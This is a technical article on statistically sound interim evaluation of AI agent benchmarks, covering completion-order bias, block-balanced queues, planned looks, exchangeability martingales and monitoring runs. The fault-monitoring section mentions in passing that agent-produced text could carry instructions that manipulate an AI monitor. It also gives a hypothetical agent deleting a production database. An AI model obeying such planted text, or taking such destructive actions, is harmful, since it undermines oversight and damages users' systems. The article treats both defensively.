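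Every model should get the items in the same order, and the evaluator should compare models only on items that all of them have reached and resolved. Comparing models on whatever each has completed can produce a false lead. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested two ways of organizing an agent on 160 episodes each. One, which used a planner and a verifier, scored 23.7% on the 76 episodes it completed. The other, a simpler loop called ReAct, scored 16.1% on the 118 it completed. If unfinished episodes count as zero, both score between 11% and 12%.

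The evaluator then chooses between planned looks and an anytime-valid method. The anytime-valid method is safer if people can see a live score, because they will look at it. Planned looks give narrower intervals, but only if the team can keep the score hidden between looks.

The last decision is what to do about timeouts, retries and late scores. This can affect a lot of runs: in the experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues, 19.3% of all runs used up their budget without producing a score. For the 1,000-task agent, reasonable rules would be:

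- A timeout counts as a failure, because the target includes the time limit.
- A task that crashes because of the infrastructure gets one retry, and its result keeps the task's original place in the order. (In Inspect, as AISI explains, a requeued item goes to the back of the queue, so the evaluator has to restore its place when computing the score.)
- A task whose grade is late stays pending until the grade arrives.

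If there is a time limit, the number of tasks running at once also needs to stay fixed. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026), a study of automated research, reran a set of machine-learning programs with fewer running at once, and the number that finished rose from 80 to 109. The original 80 got exactly the same scores, so the extra load had affected only which programs finished.

Inspect lets an operator change the time limit during a run, even for tasks already in progress. It logs the change, its author and, if given, the reason. This helps with auditing, but the run then no longer measures the target the team wrote down.

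### Blocks that keep subjects in proportion

The early part of a shuffled queue has the right mix of task types only on average. Suppose the 1,000 tasks are 500 coding, 300 data-analysis and 200 web-research tasks. The first 100 tasks in a plain shuffle include 20 web-research tasks on average, but the actual number typically differs from that by about 4.

A block-balanced order removes this variation. The evaluator shuffles each subject separately, divides the tasks into 100 blocks, each with five coding, three data-analysis and two web-research tasks, and then shuffles the tasks within each block. The mix is exactly right after every 10 tasks, but generally not in the middle of a block. Shuffling within blocks gives every task the same chance of landing in any given position, so the average score at any point chosen in advance is unbiased, even in the middle of a block.

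The smallest balanced block has N/g tasks, where N is the size of the benchmark and g is the largest number that divides every subject's task count. Here g is 100, so a block has 10 tasks. If the subjects had 501, 299 and 200 tasks, g would be 1 and the order could be exactly balanced only after all 1,000 tasks. The evaluator could still keep each subject within one task of its share at every planned look, and weight the subject averages by their exact shares to correct for the rounding.

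Blocks reduce the noise only a little. If the agent solves 55% of the coding tasks, 35% of the data-analysis tasks and 10% of the web-research tasks, blocks lower the standard error after 100 tasks from 4.6 points to 4.3. They help more with breakdowns by subject, because no subject is short of results.

Huang requires a similar balance before drawing any conclusion. After k tasks, a group with n of the benchmark's N tasks must have supplied at least kn/N of those k, rounded down, and never fewer than one. After a quarter of the tasks, a plain shuffle failed this test in 99.96% of replays on both SWE-bench Lite and AppWorld, a test of agents that operate apps. A failure can be minor, because it takes only one group being a single task short, and a shuffled score is unbiased anyway.

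When an evaluation repeats the whole benchmark several times, each repetition can serve as one large block. In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026), every model answers every item before the next repetition begins, so the balance is exact at the end of each repetition.

#### Why blocks and item-by-item bets don't mix

The betting method for a fixed benchmark assumes that the next item is equally likely to be any unseen item. This is false in a block-balanced order, because after nine tasks in a block, the subject of the tenth is certain. The evaluator can fix this by treating each block's average score as a single result. The blocks are in random order, so the guarantee holds at block ends.

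But betting on block averages takes more items. In the earlier example, where only model A is right on 12% of items and only model B on 8%, a gambler betting on single items needed about 740 items to reach 20. Betting on averages of ten items, with the largest stake in Khosravi and Huo's default set, takes about 1,700. A block's average difference is usually close to zero, so even a large stake wins little. Blocks therefore work best with planned looks, and a plain shuffle works best with anytime-valid methods.

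### One run at three looks

Suppose the team runs the 1,000 tasks in blocks, with 100 tasks in progress at a time. It plans two interim looks, when the first 300 tasks in the queue all have results and when the first 600 do, and a final look at the end. It allows a 2.5% chance of error at each interim look, so the chance that either interval misses the full score is about 5% at most. If s is the score on the first n tasks, the interval is

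s ± 2.24 √[(1 − n/N) × s(1 − s)/n].

This ignores the blocks, which makes it slightly wider than necessary. The dashboard should print something like this:

| | Look 1 | Look 2 | End of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 420 | 720 | 994 |
| Running | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Not started | 480 | 180 | 0 |
| Crashed twice, no score | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Score on the planned tasks | 126/300 = 42.0% | 243/600 = 40.5% | – |
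| Interval for the full score | 36.7–47.3% | 37.7–43.3% | – |
| Guaranteed range | 19.6–77.6% | 31.1–59.1% | 40.5–41.1% |
| Permitted claim about the 45% target | Undecided | Below 45% | Below 45% |

At the first look, 420 tasks have finished and the agent has solved 196 of them, or 46.7%. The dashboard shouldn't show that figure as a score. The figure includes 120 tasks from beyond the first 300, which were counted because they finished quickly, and the agent solved 58% of those. A team that saw 46.7% would think the agent was on course to pass.

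The guaranteed range can use all 420 results because it makes no assumption about the rest. It doesn't help with the decision at the first look, but after the last task it is enough to decide on its own. Six tasks have no score at that point, and the agent would fall short of 45% even if it had solved all six.

At the second look, the team may say that the agent falls short of 45% and may stop launching new tasks. If it stops, it should publish the interval along with the 40.5%. The team cannot claim that the agent solves 40.5% of the benchmark, or that it is better at coding than another agent, since the plan doesn't include a comparison between agents.

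### Comparing finished and pending tasks

At any look, the evaluator can check whether the finished tasks resemble the pending ones on facts known before the run, such as subject, length of the instructions, or an earlier model's result. At the first look, the 520 tasks that have started might compare like this:

| Known before the run | Finished (420) | Running (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 52% | 40% |
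| Data analysis | 30% | 28% |
| Web research | 17% | 32% |
| Solved by an earlier model | 41% | 22% |

To see whether such gaps could be chance, the evaluator repeatedly picks 100 of the 520 tasks at random and counts the web-research tasks in each draw. The average is 20, with a standard deviation of 3.6. The 100 tasks still running include 32, so web research is clearly slower and the finished tasks under-represent it.

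The comparison should use only facts that the run cannot affect. Tokens used so far, for example, will differ between running and finished tasks simply because the running tasks haven't finished.

Comparing the first 300 tasks in the queue with the other 700 is also a useful check on the shuffle, because the two groups should differ only by chance. If the first 300 are much easier for earlier models, the shuffle probably didn't work, perhaps because somebody applied the seed after cutting the dataset.

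A comparison that finds no problem doesn't show that the finished tasks are representative. Like the adjustment with a reference model, it misses the bias that arises when all tasks are equally hard but the agent takes longer when it fails.

### Testing the order as results arrive

The evaluator can also check whether results are related to their arrival order by ranking each new result among those received so far. If the results are exchangeable, the new result is equally likely to take any rank. If new results keep ranking near one end, the results are related to when they arrive.

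Vovk describes a test built on this idea. The evaluator gives every result a strangeness score, which can be almost anything: how hard earlier models found the item, how long the run took, or whether the answer was wrong. The conformal p-value of the nth result is

p = (number of stranger results + θ × number of equally strange results) / n,

where both counts cover the first n results, including the new one, and θ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the results are exchangeable, the p-values are independent of each other and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

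A gambler then bets that the p-values aren't uniform. Before each result, the gambler picks a nonnegative function f(p) that averages 1 over p from 0 to 1. When the result arrives, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by f(p). The bet has no expected profit if the p-values are uniform. For example, f(p) = 2(1 − p) pays off when p-values are small.

Suppose an item's strangeness is the percentage of earlier models that failed it, and the items arrive roughly from easy to hard. To keep the arithmetic simple, θ is 0.5 throughout.

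| Result | Earlier models that failed | Harder results so far | p-value | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 15% | 0 | 0.250 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 12% | 1 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 30% | 0 | 0.125 | 1.75 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 35% | 0 | 0.100 | 1.80 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 28% | 2 | 0.417 | 1.17 | 5.5 |
| 7 | 50% | 0 | 0.071 | 1.86 | 10.2 |
| 8 | 60% | 0 | 0.063 | 1.88 | 19.2 |
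| 9 | 55% | 1 | 0.167 | 1.67 | 32.0 |
| 10 | 70% | 0 | 0.050 | 1.90 | 60.8 |
| 11 | 75% | 0 | 0.045 | 1.91 | 116.0 |

For the sixth result, two of the five earlier items are harder, so p is (2 + 0.5)/6, or 0.417. Wealth passes 20 at the ninth result and 100 at the eleventh.

Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues (2012), in *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line*, suggest 20 and 100 as convenient thresholds. If the results are exchangeable, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the martingale ever reaches 20 to at most 5%, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 to at most 1%. An evaluator who runs several tests at once has to add these chances, so three tests with a threshold of 100 have up to a 3% chance of at least one false alarm.

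Vovk reports the results of such a test on a well-known collection of 9,298 handwritten digits. The gambler's final wealth was about 5 × 10¹⁸ with the digits in their original order and 0.014 after a random shuffle.

#### Why the gambler must not see the results

The gambler may use earlier p-values to choose a bet, but not the results themselves. Suppose a shuffled benchmark has five easy items and five hard ones, and the first four to arrive are all easy. Five of the remaining six are then hard, so a gambler who knew this would bet on a hard item next and usually win, even though the order is random. The gambler can't learn this from the p-values, because each one only ranks a result against those that have already arrived.

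One might hope to find a cleverer bet on the raw results that stays fair. Vovk notes that there isn't one: if a gambler sees all the data and the game has to be fair for every exchangeable process, their wealth can never change. With right-or-wrong answers this takes one line to check. Suppose a right answer multiplies wealth by a and a wrong one by b. The bet is fair for a model with success rate r if

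ra + (1 − r)b = 1.

This has to hold for every r. Setting r to 1 gives a = 1, and setting it to 0 gives b = 1, so the gambler can't bet at all. Ranking the results makes a bet possible because it discards the success rate.

#### What an alarm means

An alarm is unsurprising when the test takes results in completion order, and it mainly confirms that the average of finished items is unreliable. An alarm is more informative when the queue was shuffled and the test takes results in launch order. Those results should be exchangeable, so either the shuffle failed or something changed during the run, such as the grader, the model behind the API, or the server load. With a block-balanced order, the evaluator should test block averages, because single items within a block are not fully exchangeable.

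### What these tests miss

The test's most serious gap is that it can miss bias that is present from the first result and stays constant. In the earlier sorted benchmark, the 400 easy items come first. Until item 401, the test can only compare easy items with each other, and their results look exchangeable, so it will probably not flag a problem even though the running score is 24 points too high.

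In *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), Vovk, Petej and colleagues deal with this by first running a calibration set through the test. They trained models to predict the quality of white wines, fed the test about 1,100 more white wines, and then switched to red ones. In one setup, wealth climbed to around 10⁷⁰. The choice of strangeness score strongly affected how quickly the test raised an alarm. In a second experiment, the median delay at a threshold of 100 was 29 red wines with the best score and 720 with the worst.

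An evaluator can do the same with earlier models' results by drawing a random sample from the whole benchmark, running those items' failure rates through the test, and then continuing with the items that arrive. If the arrivals are all easy, the test can now detect it. The new model's own scores can't serve as the calibration set because nobody has a representative sample of them yet.

Late changes are hard to detect for a different reason. A gambler who keeps betting against a well-shuffled stream loses about a quarter of their money per result with the bet in the table, and has almost nothing left to bet with after a few hundred results. The usual remedy, CUSUM, compares current wealth with its lowest earlier value and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches a threshold c. But its guarantee is weaker, ensuring only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least c results. A threshold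 of 100 is therefore far too low for a run of 1,000, while a threshold of 20,000 would keep the chance of any false alarm in such a run to 5%.

Simple bets can't detect some patterns in arrival order. If items of medium difficulty come first, followed by a mixture of very easy and very hard ones, the later p-values cluster near 0 and 1 while their average stays near 0.5. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, points out that bets linear in p respond only to changes in the average, and offers curved bets that can detect changes in spread. Fedorova and colleagues instead estimate the shape of the distribution from earlier p-values and bet according to that estimate.

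An alarm can also fade. Vovk and colleagues saw wealth stop growing in some runs once red wines had become typical of the data. The evaluator should therefore record both the highest wealth reached and the current wealth.

No test on the results that have arrived can show how the pending ones will turn out. Low wealth is a reason to keep going, but it does not show that the score is right.

### Replaying finished runs

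A team with complete logs can check how its dashboard would have behaved. The logs must record when each item started, finished, was scored and became visible. These times can differ by more than people expect. For example, Inspect holds finished items in a buffer and writes them to the log in batches.

The evaluator replays each run in its true arrival order and computes what the dashboard would have shown at every moment, then replays it in several thousand random orders. If the true order gives much larger errors than nearly all the random ones, arrival order is the problem. If a stopping rule makes too many wrong claims in the random orders too, the rule is flawed.

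An evaluation pipeline should count undecided cases as well as wrong ones. In Huang's replays of SWE-bench Verified, a quarter of the tasks was enough to keep wrong verdicts within the 5% limit, but 93.64% of the comparisons were still undecided at that point. It took 90% of the tasks to bring the undecided share below 25%, compared with only 15% on AppWorld.

Huang simulated the task orders, so they don't show how real completion times would affect results. But one order, running the cheapest tasks first, comes close because cheap tasks often finish early. On tau-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests, this order covered a quarter of the tasks for 11.5% of the cost, but it never included enough tasks from every domain. It led to the wrong conclusion in four of the five comparisons where one agent truly led by more than 5 points. The test included only four agents, but a dashboard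 that averages finished tasks could easily make the same mistake.

Replays are more useful for finding a bad stopping rule than for confirming that a rule works. A rule that makes no wrong claims in 20 independent runs could still have a true error rate as high as 14%, and it takes 59 such runs to bring that bound below 5%. Replaying one run in a thousand random orders doesn't count as a thousand runs, because the model and the items are the same every time. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, the evaluator still has to rely on the mathematics of the method.

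### Shadow trials

In a shadow trial, the stopping rule runs live and records when it would have stopped, but the evaluation continues to the end. Pilditch tested optstop this way. Unlike a replay, a shadow trial also tests the software under real load, including late scores, retries and an unshuffled queue.

A shadow version of an early-stopping tool lets every item run and records which ones it would have skipped. Inspect's early-stopping interface is a convenient place to put one because, as AISI explains, the tool can add its own notes to the log.

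During the trial, nobody who can influence the run should see whether the rule would have stopped it. A team that knew might lose interest and not retry the remaining items that fail, which would spoil the full score the trial needs for comparison.

Once the team starts using the rule to stop runs, it loses this check, because stopped runs have no full score. It can keep part of the check by choosing some runs at random before they start, say one in ten, and always finishing those. The runs have to be chosen in advance because if people finish only the ones that look doubtful, the sample will make the rule look worse than it is.

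### When random order is expensive

Some evaluations run much faster when related items stay together. Fifty questions about one long document can share a cached copy of it, and software tasks from one project can share an installed environment. Randomizing the order of individual items loses this speedup.

The evaluator can shuffle the groups instead and keep the items within each group together. With groups of equal size, the average over complete groups is still unbiased at any number of groups fixed in advance. It is noisier, however, because related items tend to succeed or fail together. If each group has m items and the correlation between two scores in the same group is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about

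1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For groups of ten with a within-group correlation of 0.3, the variance is 3.7 times as large, so the standard error nearly doubles. Whether grouping is worth the lost precision depends on how much time it saves.

Another idea is to run the items in the fastest order but reveal the scores in a random one. The numbers are then unbiased but arrive late. If 1,000 items run in file order and the dashboard waits for 100 randomly chosen ones, the last of those will on average be about the 991st to run.

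Grouping causes a separate problem when an evaluation repeats each task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) warns that runs launched together can be correlated because they share infrastructure, so several attempts may fail for the same reason. Spreading a task's attempts across batches avoids this and adds little overhead if each batch still keeps related tasks together.

### Watching for faults without estimating the score

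Waiting for slow items and hiding scores between looks can delay bad news. A grader might mark every answer wrong for six hours, or an agent might do something dangerous on the third task. If the rules for estimating a score also governed alarms, nobody would find out until the next planned look.

Alarms don't need those rules. If an agent deletes a production database once, the team knows that it can happen, regardless of when the task finished. Likewise, 30 crashes in ten minutes are a reason to intervene, whatever order the tasks finish in. The evaluator can therefore show faults on one screen that updates constantly and the score on another that follows the plan.

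The fault screen needs very little information about performance. UK AISI's documentation for Inspect describes commands that list each item's status, running time, idle time and current activity, and give separate counts of errors, refusals and retried requests. A long idle time suggests that an item has stalled. By default, the commands leave out text produced by the agent, because it could contain instructions that manipulate an AI system watching the run. This precaution matters more as teams hand monitoring to AI. UK AISI's *Running Evals* points users to add-ons that teach coding agents to monitor evaluations and catch stalls.

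For regular polling, Inspect's documentation suggests scoring only completed items, because a running item's time limit keeps counting down while Inspect holds the item for scoring. For agents, however, the score from completed items is the one most exposed to completion-order bias. A team that wants a live score should compute it from the log in launch order.

#### Faults that only scores reveal

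Some faults, such as a broken grader, show up only in scores. The evaluator can catch many of these with control items whose correct score is known, such as a reference solution that must pass and an empty answer that must fail. The evaluator runs these items through the same grader at regular intervals and excludes them from the benchmark average.

Another option is an automatic check that reads the scores but reports only whether they are plausible. It might pause the run if the agent solves fewer than 5 or more than 45 of the first 50 tasks in launch order. An agent with a true rate of 40% would almost never trigger it. The upper limit is as important as the lower one, because a team that looks for bugs only after bad results will miss the bugs that raise the score.

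#### Interventions

People who watch a run closely will be tempted to help the agent. *Babysitting Evals (ACP Control Channel)*, a guide from the AI evaluation organization METR, describes how to follow an agent's conversation live, send it messages, and cancel a single tool call or a whole task. These controls are useful when a command hangs, but intervening can also change the score, particularly if the operator can see that the agent is about to fail.

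The plan should therefore list the faults that justify an intervention, such as 20 minutes without activity, and state what happens to the task afterwards. When an operator cancels a running item in Inspect, the default is to score the work done so far, but the operator can also record an error or leave the item without a score. The plan should specify which of these to use, because an operator who decided after reading the conversation would in effect be choosing the result.

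Even a pause can affect the score. If an operator pauses the run in Inspect so that agents stop at their next model call, the paused time still counts toward their wall-clock limits. An hour's pause during a provider outage could turn most of the tasks in progress into timeouts, which the 1,000-task plan would count as agent failures. A pause that only stops new tasks from starting doesn't have this effect.

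When a fault has corrupted some results, the team should rerun every task from the affected period, including those the agent solved. Rerunning only the failures gives the agent a second chance at those tasks while keeping its lucky successes. In the three-look example, if a fault affected tasks 200 to 260, the team would postpone the first look until all 61 had new results, even if the old ones looked fine.
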